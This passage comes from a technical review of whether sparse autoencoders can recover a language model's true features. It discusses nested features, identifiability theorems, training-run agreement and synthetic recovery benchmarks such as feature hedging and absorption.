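For larger models, the evidence comes from supervised directions. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built 32 axes, such as soft–hard, in Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each axis was the mean difference in activations across ten pairs of antonyms. The cosine similarities between axes closely followed the correlations between the same scales in a survey in which 1,750 people rated 360 words. Three principal components explained more than 45 per cent of the variance among the axes in the smaller model and more than 33 per cent in the larger, compared with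 about 9 per cent for orthogonal axes. Steering a word along one axis also shifted the model's ratings on other axes, in proportion to their cosine similarity with the steered axis.

These axes are differences of means, so correlated sources would make them overlap even if the atoms were orthogonal. Steering along such a mixed axis would also affect other sources. The results are consistent with those from the small network, but they do not establish that the atoms are aligned.

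### Hierarchy and the variety of supports

Nested features rule out a unique dictionary, so it matters whether language models have them. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, argue that nesting follows from what features mean, since an activation that encodes "corgi" must also encode "dog". They built an SAE in which a child latent can fire only if its parent does, and it reconstructed Gemma 2 2B activations better than a standard SAE. Some of the gain may come from extra capacity, because a child latent can fire alongside each active parent.

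*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear maps recover parent-child relations in five domains and four models, from subspaces of roughly 150 to 250 dimensions. Intervening along the resulting directions changed the models' next-token predictions. The models therefore encode hierarchies, but recovering a relation does not show that the parent feature is active on every token where the child feature is active.

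Text statistics give a lower estimate of the dependence. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) measured how often words co-occur in text depending on their distance in WordNet, a database that links specific nouns to more general ones. Their fitted curve implies that words one step apart co-occur about 1.8 times as often as they would if they were independent, and words two steps apart about 1.2 times as often. A text can mention an owl without using the word "bird", so word counts understate the nesting of the concepts.

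In Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score possible next tokens, the difference between a child concept's vector and its parent's was nearly orthogonal to the parent's vector. Vectors computed from co-occurrence alone had the same property, so this near-orthogonality need not reflect a special mechanism for hierarchies.

This geometry fits both t = 0 and t = 1 in the ambiguity for nested features, so the child's atom could be either the difference alone or the child's whole vector. We therefore cannot tell from near-orthogonality which atoms the network uses.

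### How many tokens rare features need

Features can also lack variety simply because they are rare. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) describes latents that fire less than once in 100,000 tokens as almost dead, so 10⁻⁵ is a reasonable rate for a rare feature. The table applies the earlier estimate, 3/r tokens for a 95 per cent chance of seeing an event of probability r, to two features that each fire at a rate of 10⁻⁵:

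| Chance that one fires, given that the other does | Tokens to see the first without the second | Tokens to see both together | Joint firings expected in a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (independent) | 3 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 0.1 |
| 50% | 6 × 10⁵ | 6 × 10⁵ | 5,000 |
| 99% | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁵ | 9,900 |
| 99.9% | 3 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁵ | 9,990 |

A billion tokens is a typical amount of data. Sun and colleagues trained their own SAEs on that many, and Muchane and colleagues used a billion activations. At this scale, two independent rare features will probably never fire together, so zero co-occurrences are consistent with both independence and mutual exclusion, though they rule out a strong positive association.

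Missing pairs of this kind do little harm, because uniqueness depends mainly on seeing each feature without the other. A billion tokens are enough for that even in the last row, where each feature appears without the other about ten times. However, so few examples may not influence an SAE's training.

These counts are for independent draws, but tokens are not independent. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the signal along a feature's direction persists after the feature fires. Past feature activations from the same document also improved the reconstruction of later tokens, but those from other documents did not. Lubana and colleagues found that the span of the previous 500 activations explains up to 80 per cent of the variance of the current one. Some of this is expected by chance, since 500 random directions in 2,000 dimensions would explain a quarter of the variance of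 unstructured data. If a feature fires in runs of 20 tokens, it takes 20 times as many tokens to see it fire on the same number of separate occasions, so the 3 × 10⁸ in the last row becomes 6 × 10⁹.

For larger supports, such as 40 active sources, Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem requires many samples with exactly the same active set. A billion tokens would hardly ever repeat such a set if the sources were independent. Repeated passages would repeat it, but identical text gives identical activations, so the repeats would add no new values.

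### Magnitudes and the number of atoms

The values of active features have to vary enough to span their subspace. Rescaling every activation to length 1, as Muchane and colleagues did, ties the magnitudes together but does not reduce the number of dimensions they span. Whether a parent's value stays in a nearly fixed ratio to its child's matters most, because absorption then lowers the training loss. SAE latents do not measure this ratio reliably, because absorption changes the parent latent's value. Regression probes for both concepts, fitted on labelled text, could estimate the ratio without an SAE.

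The number of atoms is also unknown, and it cannot be inferred from the width of the layer. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that if few features are active at once, the number a layer can hold is exponential in its number of neurons, and the next layer can still read them linearly. For a fixed accuracy, a width of order k² log K is enough to hold K features with k active at once.

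The number may not be well defined. A study of a counting task, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of interpretability research, found that a model's representation of position can be described either as a family of discrete features or as one curved, multidimensional feature. Similarly, an antipodal pair of directions can be counted as two atoms with non-negative coefficients or as one atom with a signed coefficient.

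When activations for the months form a circle, they could be described by twelve sparse sources or two dense coordinates. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the shape matches how often the features co-occur. In their word data, this check favours twelve sources. They also found a circle in a small network trained on addition modulo 113, whose inputs had no such correlations. The network's accuracy was 94 per cent when they kept only the circle's sine and cosine directions and 3 per cent when they removed them, so a few dense coordinates describe that network better.

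### The conditions one by one

| Condition | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Activations are linear sums of single directions | SAEs explain much of the variance, but part of their error does not shrink as they grow, and some features need several dimensions | Doubtful |
| Few features are active at once | A dense subspace persists through retraining tests, and intrinsic dimension rises along a text | Violated by dense features, unknown for the rest |
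| The dictionary is well conditioned | Related features align in small networks, and supervised axes overlap in large ones | Doubtful |
| Supports vary, for weakly associated features | Even features that fire once in 100,000 tokens appear apart thousands of times in a billion tokens | Met |
| Supports vary, for nested features | The meaning of concepts implies nesting, and models encode hierarchies, but nobody has observed the true supports | Probably violated |
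| Magnitudes vary freely | SAE latents cannot show whether parents and children keep a fixed ratio | Unknown |
| Noise is small | SAE error far exceeds what the theorems allow, but it mixes noise with missing features | Doubtful |
| The number of atoms is known | Width does not determine it, and some structures allow several counts | Violated |

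## Identifiability theorems for sparse autoencoders

We can test an SAE by training it again from a different random start and comparing the two dictionaries, even though we can't compare its atoms with the language model's true features. If the dictionaries disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so agreement between runs is necessary for recovering the true features.

However, different runs can agree on the wrong atoms. This happens when an absorbed dictionary gives sparser codes than the true one, because every run that finds the sparsest codes then returns the absorbed dictionary.

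### How far training runs agree

Nelson and colleagues call an SAE nearly identifiable if any two training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to the order and sign of the atoms. Their theory builds on this definition, which requires no assumptions about how the data were generated.

Earlier findings on stability seem to conflict, partly because they concern different things. Nelson and colleagues cite Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), who compared dictionaries and argued that TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest entries of their codes and set the rest to zero, are stable. They also cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features and that two SAEs with the same dictionary can produce very different codes.

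The training method also affects how consistent latents are across runs. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, trained SAEs with about 66,000 latents on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, using three random starts for each method. They counted a latent as consistent if both other runs contained a latent pointing in nearly the same direction. TopK SAEs were the least consistent. SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty did better, and in three of four comparisons they also beat Chen and colleagues' own method, which adjusts each latent's bias until the latent fires at a target rate. But the comparisons cover only the latents with the strongest or most selective activations, either the top 0.3 per cent (about 200 latents) or the top 0.05 per cent (about 33). The other latents could be far less stable.

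### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Two runs can produce the same dictionary but different codes. Nelson and colleagues prove this with an artificial dictionary whose atoms all lie in a k-dimensional subspace. The first k atoms are orthonormal, and two further atoms lie in the plane spanned by the last two of those k. For k = 2, the atoms could be (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. The first two can reproduce any point in the plane, and so can the other two. For example, the point (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms and also 0.745 times the sum of the other two.

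For any continuous encoder that gives k-sparse codes with this dictionary, there is another continuous encoder with the same reconstruction error whose codes have different supports on some samples. Two runs could therefore learn the same atoms but different encoders.

With k = 40, such a dictionary covers only 40 of 768 dimensions, so it could not reconstruct real activations. The theorem proves that unstable codes are possible but does not estimate how often they occur in practice. But a milder version of the problem needs only four atoms in a common plane, because whenever two of them fire together, the other two can replace them.

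### When two runs must agree

The RIP would rule out such replacements, but checking it for every set of 80 atoms is infeasible. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations of atoms that occur in the data. Their second theorem covers any two SAEs that both meet these conditions:

- For any two supports that occur, the atoms in their union satisfy the RIP inequality with a fixed δ below 1.
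- For every atom, two of the supports that occur have that atom in common and no other.
- For each support that occurs, the k active values spread over a region of positive volume, with at least some minimum density.
- The samples have bounded length, and no reconstruction error is longer than a small threshold ε.

The two dictionaries then match up to order and sign, with differences in atoms and codes that are at most proportional to ε.

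The proof follows the same plan as Garfinkle and Hillar's, except that the subspaces of the two SAEs match only approximately.

The original version had a gap, which Nelson and colleagues found while formalising the proof in the proof-checking language Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra. Matching one subspace requires k well-spread samples that share a support in both SAEs, but the original third condition guaranteed a shared support only in the first. Under the revised condition, a pigeonhole argument like the one in Hillar and Sommer's theorem gives samples that share a support in both. The second SAE has at most (K choose k) supports, so one of them must cover at least 1/(K choose k) of the region's volume.

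That step makes the constants extremely small. For the size used in Nelson and colleagues' experiments, which is also the size of the running example, their formulas give a threshold ε below 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰ of a sample's length. Even without the pigeonhole step, and with orthonormal atoms and perfectly spread codes, the theorem would require an error of at most 0.66 per cent of the length of the longest sample. For activations of length 1, this is a squared error of about 0.00004, while their SAEs for a language model have squared errors of 0.15 to 0.18. The theorem proves that agreement follows as the error goes to zero, but it does not apply to any SAE they trained.

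The first condition is easier to approach. To measure it, Nelson and colleagues take the 80 latents that respond most strongly to a sample, sum each one's squared cosine similarities with the other 79, and average the sums. Random atoms in 768 dimensions would give 79/768, or about 0.103. A TopK SAE trained on the small language model Pythia-160M gives 0.183, and adding this quantity to the training loss lowers the average to 0.114 in an SAE with signed codes. But a low average does not bound δ, because a single pair of supports with nearly dependent atoms can push δ to 1. Even for 80 random atoms, δ is about 0.75.

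Nested features violate the second condition, but the condition applies to the SAE's learned codes, and absorbed codes can meet it. The theorem would then guarantee that all SAEs meeting the conditions learn the same absorbed atoms.

### Four variants on synthetic and real activations

Nelson and colleagues compared a standard TopK SAE with three modified versions, each adding one change to the previous one. The first change allows codes of either sign and keeps the k entries largest in absolute value. This removes the need for pairs of opposite atoms, which break the first condition because they are linearly dependent. The second change adds the conditioning penalty, and the third replaces the encoder with one that refines its code over five steps.

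For the synthetic data, they drew 4,096 random unit atoms in 768 dimensions. For each code, they drew 4,096 independent Gaussian values and kept the 40 largest in absolute value. For the real data, they used activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M.

Two runs are compared by pairing each atom in one with an atom in the other and averaging the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. Code overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

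| Variant | Synthetic: dictionary similarity | Synthetic: code overlap | Pythia: dictionary similarity | Pythia: code overlap | Pythia: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| Signed codes | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| Signed codes and penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| Signed codes, penalty and five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

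On synthetic data, the final version gave almost identical results in every run. It used about 82 million samples, whereas the uniqueness theorems for overcomplete dictionaries require about 10⁹⁸ for a problem of this size. The results were compared between runs, not with the true dictionary, but the runs probably found the true atoms because the squared error was 0.001 on noiseless data. When the true atoms came in clusters, dictionary similarity between runs fell to 0.932 and code overlap to 0.873.

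TopK performed poorly because the true sources take both signs. An SAE with non-negative codes would need 8,192 atoms to represent them, and this one had only 4,096.

The synthetic codes are also unusually easy because their supports are uniformly random, so no two sources co-fire more often than chance and none are nested. We cannot infer from success on such data what would happen with correlated features.

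On Pythia, the version that had done best on synthetic data had the lowest reconstruction error but the least stable dictionary and codes. Its overlap of 0.375 means two runs share roughly 22 of the 40 active latents, compared with about 31 for signed codes alone. The five-step encoder also did worst on activations from the vision model DINOv2, with an overlap of 0.356 against 0.519 for TopK.

Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different places. Features in real activations may also be nested or nearly nested. Several dictionaries would then fit about equally well, and a more flexible encoder could reach more of them. Comparing the losses of individual runs would help distinguish these explanations, because runs that reach the same loss with different atoms suggest that the data are ambiguous.

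Instability made little difference to one practical use of SAEs, detecting pre-specified concepts. When Nelson and colleagues tested each SAE's latents on this task in Pythia, all four variants had accuracies between 0.906 and 0.909.

### What a near-linear encoder misses

The codes depend on the encoder as well as the dictionary. A standard SAE computes each latent from one weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, then applies a threshold or keeps the k largest results, so it cannot adjust a latent for the part of the activation that other latents already account for.

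Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives what an ideal encoder would compute. If the training loss is the squared error plus 2λ times the ℓ1 norm of a non-negative code, and the atoms have length 1, the best code satisfies

sᵢ = max(0, aᵢ · (x − b) − λ − Σ_{j≠i} (aᵢ · aⱼ) sⱼ),

where b is the bias. The sum over j subtracts the interference from other active latents, and a standard encoder has no such term. It can still give the best code if the atoms are orthogonal, or if no two atoms have a positive inner product. Neither case allows more than 2d atoms, which is 1,536 in 768 dimensions.

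*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of the problem. Three unit atoms point 120 degrees apart in a plane, the first of them along (0, 1), and the sources are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The measurement is then (0.17, 0.3). An encoder that takes the inner product with each atom and discards negative results returns the code (0.3, 0, 0), which reconstructs the measurement as (0, 0.3). A sparse solver would return (0.4, 0.2, 0), which reconstructs it exactly. This code also differs from the true sources, because the three atoms add up to zero and subtracting 0.3 from every source therefore leaves the measurement unchanged.

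In Nelson and colleagues' synthetic data, the interference on each latent has a standard deviation of about 0.66, while the weakest active sources have size 2.6. With more than 4,000 silent sources, a few will look active by chance. An encoder that knew the true atoms but used only inner products would get about five or six of the 40 active sources wrong.

To measure the gap, Nelson and colleagues ran orthogonal matching pursuit on the dictionaries their SAEs had learned. For the synthetic data and signed codes, the overlap between runs rose from 0.487 with the SAEs' own encoders to 0.914 with matching pursuit. The dictionaries were the same in both cases, so the encoders caused most of the disagreement. Switching to the five-step encoder also raised dictionary similarity from 0.933 to 0.999, which suggests that poor codes during training had made the learned atoms slightly inaccurate.

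On Pythia, matching pursuit lowered the overlap for signed codes from 0.631 to 0.398. A solver that searches for the best code can be less stable than a crude encoder if several codes are almost equally good, because small differences between two dictionaries then change which code it chooses. Better conditioning should reduce such near-ties, and the overlap under matching pursuit rose to 0.472 with the conditioning penalty. The five-step encoder's lower error shows that a near-linear encoder misses better codes on real activations, but finding better codes has not made the results more stable.

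### A condition on every optimal dictionary

Dorrell sets the encoder aside and studies which dictionaries and codes can minimise the same loss. The analysis assumes nothing about the data, not even that it is a sparse sum of features. In an optimal solution, no small change to one latent's code can lower the loss, which restricts how the latents can relate to each other.

Take any latent i and consider only the samples on which it is silent. Let s̄ⱼ be the average value of latent j over all samples. The condition is that there are non-negative weights w_n on the silent samples, adding up to 1, such that for every other latent j

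Σ_n w_n sⱼₙ / s̄ⱼ = 1 − aᵢ · aⱼ.

Geometrically, the vector of values on the right must lie in the convex hull of the rescaled codes that occur when latent i is inactive.

Let latent i be a parent and latent j its child. The child is zero on every sample where the parent is zero, so the left side is zero and aᵢ · aⱼ must be 1, which would make the two atoms identical. Distinct nested latents therefore cannot be part of an optimal solution, whatever the angle between their atoms. The identity for nested features explains why. Adding a small multiple t of the parent's atom to the child's, then rescaling the child's atom to length 1, lowers the average penalty by about 2λt(1 − aᵢ · aⱼ)s̄ⱼ. Chanin and colleagues had proved a similar result for orthogonal features of magnitude 1, and Dorrell's result covers any angle and any distribution of values.

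If the true features are nested, they are not the optimum of this loss, so better training would not help an SAE find them. Mutually exclusive latents with orthogonal atoms do satisfy the condition, as long as some samples activate none of them. An SAE can reach such a solution by absorption, or by feature splitting, which replaces a "dog" latent with one latent per breed.

Leaving the child feature out of the dictionary also distorts the parent's atom. Dorrell shows that if an SAE has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the optimal "dog" atom must tilt towards the missing labrador direction.

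Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Among the roughly 3,700 latents that fired on more than 0.5 per cent of tokens, none of 14 million ordered pairs violated it. The SAE also passed on English Wikipedia, but some pairs failed on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. At other layers of GPT-2, Dorrell found 146 violations at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, none at layers 7 and 9, and three at layer 10.

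The failures on other datasets mostly involved pairs of latents that had become nested. For example, one latent responds to foreign words in English text, and in French text it fires so widely that some grammatical latents fire only when it does. On OpenWebText, one of those grammatical latents fired without it in 2,115 of 2,129 firings. Whether two latents are nested therefore depends on both the dataset and the SAE, and a dictionary that is optimal for one dataset need not be optimal for another.

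Passing the pairwise test is weak evidence. A latent that fires on 0.5 per cent of tokens at a steady strength has a rescaled value of about 200 when it fires, and the test never requires a value above 2, so one ordinary firing without the parent is enough to pass. Partial absorption also passes, because the child's latent sometimes fires alone. Training also pushes an SAE towards solutions without nested latents, so their absence does not show that the network's own features are not nested.

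Dorrell also solves the case where the data lie along a single line and λ is small. The optimal SAE uses one latent if the variable along that line is at its minimum on more than half of the samples, and two opposite latents otherwise. This explains the antipodal pairs of dense latents that Sun and colleagues found.

If two orthonormal atoms both fire with value 1, their activations have an ℓ1 norm of 2, while a single unit-norm atom halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2. With enough latents, the optimal SAE therefore has a separate atom for each distinct direction from the bias and activates at most one latent per sample. The true features are then no longer optimal if any of them ever fire together. So feature splitting continues as the dictionary grows, and the atoms an SAE finds depend on the number of latents.

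### Theorems about recovering the true features

Some theorems guarantee that an SAE finds the true features, under assumptions about how the data arose. Dorrell summarises one by Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025). They replace the SAE's loss with an approximation that is valid when the features are sparse enough, and show that only the true features minimise it. The table compares the assumptions of two other groups with those behind Nelson and colleagues' agreement theorem.

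| Result | Dependence between sources | Sparsity | Atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, recovery | None: independent and identically distributed | Two sources almost never active at once | No positive inner products |
| Chen and colleagues, uniqueness | Any, if no two sources co-fire often | k stays constant as K grows | Nearly orthogonal |
| Chen and colleagues, training | As above, with similar firing rates | As above | Independent Gaussian vectors |
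| Nelson and colleagues, agreement between runs | Any, if the learned codes have varied supports and values | Exactly k active latents | Well conditioned on supports that occur |

Cui and colleagues assume both independence and extreme sparsity. When only source i is active, the inner product of x with its atom is exactly the source's value. The inner products with every other atom are zero or negative, so a simple encoder discards them and the code is exact. With 4,096 independent sources, keeping samples with two or more active sources below 1 per cent requires an average of less than about 0.15 active sources per sample, compared with 40 in the running example. The sparsity assumption also makes independence almost irrelevant, because nearly every nonzero sample is a multiple of one atom and clustering the samples by direction recovers the dictionary. The condition on inner products again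 limits K to 1,536 in 768 dimensions.

Cui and colleagues conclude that SAEs generally fail when features are less sparse. But their examples show failures in the codes, not in the atoms. In the example with three atoms, the true dictionary still minimizes their loss.

Chen and colleagues' uniqueness theorem limits how often sources fire together, without making probabilistic assumptions about them. For any two sources, the share of one's firings in which the other is also active must be much smaller than 1/√K, which is 1.6 per cent for K = 4,096. Independent sources in the running example co-fire in about 1 per cent of each other's firings, so even they barely qualify. A feature that fires on 10 per cent of tokens independently of the others breaks the limit, and so does a nested child, because its parent is active in 100 per cent of its firings. The theorem allows sources that exclude each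 other but almost no positive dependence. In simulations with 256 features, Chen and colleagues found that recovery dropped sharply as the share approached 1/√K, which suggests that the limit matters for training too.

The theorem does not require K to be known. If another dictionary satisfies the same conditions but has more atoms than the true one, its atoms fall into groups that combine into the true atoms. Feature splitting can therefore occur without making the true dictionary ambiguous.

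Their second theorem shows that a simplified version of their training algorithm finds the features in a small number of steps. The proof assumes independence in the dictionary, whose atoms must have independent Gaussian entries. This is a substantial assumption, because related features in small networks tend to align. The features must also fire at similar rates, but in language models some fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens and others on about one in 100,000.

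The proof also requires a very wide SAE. Ignoring lower-order terms, K features require at least K^1.5 latents, which is 262,144 latents for 4,096 features. Far fewer were enough in simulations, probably because interactions between latents during training, which the proof leaves out, keep them from learning the same feature twice. The theorem guarantees each feature at least one latent that points in nearly the right direction. At the minimum width, that could be as few as one latent in 64. The theorem guarantees nothing about the others, and there is no way to tell from a single run which latents are right.

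## Experiments with known, correlated features

Researchers can measure recovery directly if they choose the atoms A and codes s, compute x = As, and train an SAE on x alone. Failures are harder to explain. The SAE may have too few latents, the activations may have too few dimensions, training may stop at a poor solution, or dependence between features may favour a wrong dictionary. Most experiments vary several of these at once.

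### Too few latents

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) first trained an SAE with a single latent on two orthogonal features in 50 dimensions, each with magnitude 1 when active. The first feature fired on 25 per cent of samples. When the second fired independently, the latent learned the first feature exactly. When the second was a child of the first, firing only when the first did and on 20 per cent of those samples, the latent learned a mixture of the two, with the child component about a quarter the size of the parent component. The paper calls this mixing hedging.

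The squared error explains it. If one direction has to represent both features and the bias is zero, the best direction is the leading eigenvector of E[xxᵀ]. For a child that accompanies a share c of its parent's firings, this eigenvector lies at an angle φ from the parent's atom, where

tan 2φ = 2c/(1 − c).

The child's component is 0.24 times the parent's for c = 0.2, which agrees with the trained SAE, and 0.85 times for c = 0.75. A stronger sparsity penalty does not help, because the mixed latent fires on exactly the same samples as a correct one would.

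Hedging can also occur without nesting. With a weak positive correlation, the latent again mixed the two features unless the penalty was strong. With a negative correlation, the latent learned a negative component of the second feature regardless of the penalty.

An SAE with two latents recovered both correlated features, even with the weak penalty that had allowed hedging, so dependence alone does not necessarily prevent recovery. But the correlations in these tests were only about 0.13 and −0.11. In the positive case, the first feature fired in 40 per cent of the samples where the second did, which is below the ℓ1 norm's limit of one half for non-negative sources. The results agree with the theory but do not test it near that limit.

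Widening an SAE reduces hedging, which occurs when a feature has no latent of its own, but increases absorption, which occurs when parent and child features both have one. A Matryoshka SAE reduces absorption by requiring its first few latents to reconstruct x without the rest, so a parent latent in this first group can't depend on a child latent outside it. But the first group is itself a narrow SAE, so it hedges. In a test with one parent and three equally frequent children, Chanin and colleagues found a weight for the first group's loss at which the two errors roughly cancelled. When the children had different firing rates, no single weight worked for all of them.

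*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a more favorable result for narrow dictionaries. Under its theorem, a dictionary with fewer than K atoms recovers the most prevalent true atoms if its sparsity is chosen well and its error is within a constant factor of the best possible. The basic version assumes that, of any two features, each sometimes fires without the other, and an adjusted version covers hierarchies.

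The theorem and the hedging experiments are compatible because Peng and colleagues count an atom as recovered when its cosine similarity with a learned atom exceeds a threshold. The hedged latent's cosine similarity with the parent's atom is 0.97 for c = 0.2, which would exceed most thresholds, but only 0.76 for c = 0.75.

### Failure with independent features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave SAEs a task that was easier in one respect, because the features were independent and there was one latent available for each. They used 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and set the SAEs' sparsity to match. They compared a TopK SAE with Matryoshka, BatchTopK (which caps the average number of active latents over a batch) and JumpReLU (which learns a threshold for each latent) SAEs.

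With equal firing rates, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the atoms. The other three methods explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the atoms. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 true atoms had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned atom.

An unrelated dictionary could explain that much variance. Suppose one draws 3,200 new random atoms, picks the 20 with the largest inner products with x, and fits their values by least squares. Each chosen atom has a cosine similarity of only about 0.28 with x, but by a rough calculation the 20 together explain about 68 per cent of the variance. In 100 dimensions, a dictionary of 3,200 atoms can approximate almost any vector reasonably well.

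Since TopK succeeded on the same data, neither the number of dimensions nor the amount of data can explain why the others failed. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a strict cap on the number of active features in each sample leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find. TopK succeeded even though its cap was usually slightly wrong, since the true number of active features varied across samples with a standard deviation of about 4.5.

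Unequal firing rates made recovery harder. When the rates ranged from about three in a million to 6 per cent, TopK recovered 43 per cent of the atoms and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most frequent. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance.

The same team then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while keeping each atom's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. These SAEs explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for ordinary BatchTopK SAEs, and their latents were nearly as easy to describe in words (0.88 against 0.90 on an automated test). An SAE can therefore score highly on these measures even if its atoms stay close to random directions.

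Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, show how quickly recovery can collapse as K grows. They used independent features in 768 dimensions, with 60 active on average, a million samples, and between 3,072 and 12,288 atoms. The table gives the mean cosine similarity between true and learned atoms after one-to-one matching, for equal firing rates:

| K | k ln(K/k) | SAE with an ℓ1 penalty | TopK |
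|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 236 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 278 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 302 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 319 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Random atoms would score about 0.14 in the last row, so TopK learned almost nothing there. It also did worse than the ℓ1 penalty, although it did far better than the other methods in the previous experiment, so the best type of SAE depends on the problem.

Choi and colleagues then replaced the encoder with ℓ1 minimisation for each sample, refitted the nonzero values, and penalised similarity between atoms that were active together. This recovered the dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 combinations of the four values of K and four distributions of firing rates. The data were therefore sufficient to recover the dictionary, and the standard SAEs failed because of how they were trained.

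Solving for better codes after training raised the correlation between true and learned codes from 0.86 to 0.95 for TopK with 3,072 atoms, but the correlation stayed at 0.02 with 12,288 atoms. The codes have to be good during training, while the atoms are still changing, as the synthetic results of Nelson and colleagues also suggested.

In these tests, agreement between training runs predicted recovery well, with a correlation of 0.90 for the dictionaries. But the features were independent, so the runs could not have converged on an absorbed dictionary.

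### Varying the share of nested pairs

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, varied nesting directly. The experiment used 256 random atoms in 64 dimensions, arranged in 128 pairs, of which a chosen share γ were nested. Plascencia trained SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty and 256 or 512 latents. Recovery required every true atom to have its own learned atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A learned atom counted as a merge if it was close to a weighted sum of two true atoms.

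Theory predicts merging for nested features, at least when there are only two. None of the 200 runs recovered the dictionary, but none merged features either. The results for 256 latents and the strongest penalty were:

| Share of pairs nested | Mean active features | k ln(K/k) | Median best cosine | Mean active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 28 | 0.58 | 123 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 23 | 0.58 | 122 |
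| 1 | 4.1 | 17 | 0.47 | 115 |

Random atoms would have a median best cosine of about 0.34, so the SAEs learned something about the dictionary, but very little. Recovery failed just as completely without nesting, so dependence can't be the only cause.

Reconstruction was nevertheless almost perfect because the penalty had not made the codes sparse enough for accuracy to depend on finding the right atoms. In every setting, the SAEs used at least 75 active latents on average, and 64 linearly independent atoms are enough to reproduce any vector in 64 dimensions.

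The share of nested pairs also changes how often features fire. A parent, or any feature outside a nested pair, fires on one sample in 32. A nested child fires only when its parent fires and its own one-in-32 draw succeeds, so it fires on one sample in 1,024. In the training set of 262,144 samples, a nested child fires about 256 times, compared with about 8,192 times for any other feature.

Rarity makes the child's atom harder to learn, while having fewer active features makes each code easier to find. The fall in the median cosine at γ = 1 could therefore come from nesting, rarity or both. A fair control would let the same children fire independently on one sample in 1,024. The small effect of γ elsewhere does not show that nesting is harmless, because recovery was already too poor to fall much further.

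Plascencia ruled out some simpler explanations. Doubling the training time in one setting left the median cosine unchanged at 0.73. Training on random batches instead of the whole dataset gave no recoveries or merges in another 3,300 runs, which covered the full range of penalties and values of γ. A third of these runs had only 128 latents and could not have succeeded. Using 512 latents instead of 256 helped more, raising the share of matched atoms from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent. All the runs used the same 256 true atoms, so they provide little evidence about how results vary between dictionaries.

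### A large hierarchy

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a benchmark closer in size to a language model, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and 34 active on average. Of these features, 10,880 form 128 trees, in which each parent has up to four children and at most one of those children can fire at a time. To avoid the confound with rarity, the generator raises each child's own firing probability to compensate for the samples in which its parent does not fire.

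The recommended SAEs have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models are probably also too narrow. The test therefore includes hedging, so imperfect recovery can't be attributed to dependence alone.

Absorption is likely too. The generator assigns the most frequent features to the tops of the trees, so all but 128 of the 4,096 most frequent features are nested children. It also scales each child's magnitude with its parent's, which keeps the ratio between them nearly fixed and so favours absorption. If every child's atom fully absorbed its ancestors' atoms, the mean cosine similarity for these 4,096 features would be about 0.58.

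*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports scores between 0.56 and 0.79 for 35 SAEs of five types. This range is compatible with partial absorption, though hedging and poor optimisation would also lower the scores.

Matryoshka SAEs consistently had the best-aligned atoms and the most accurate latents, despite poor reconstruction. Their best mean F1 score was about 0.88. F1 combines the share of a latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's firings that the latent detects. SAEs that use matching pursuit to select latents reconstructed the data best but recovered the features poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs had similar results to each other, between these two extremes.

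Supervised linear probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect these features, and a lack of dimensions does not explain the SAEs' lower scores.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed one property at a time:

- **Superposition.** They varied d from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, most SAEs explained less variance. Matching pursuit explained more, while its recovery got worse. A flexible solver can use the many overlapping atoms to approximate x without choosing the right ones.
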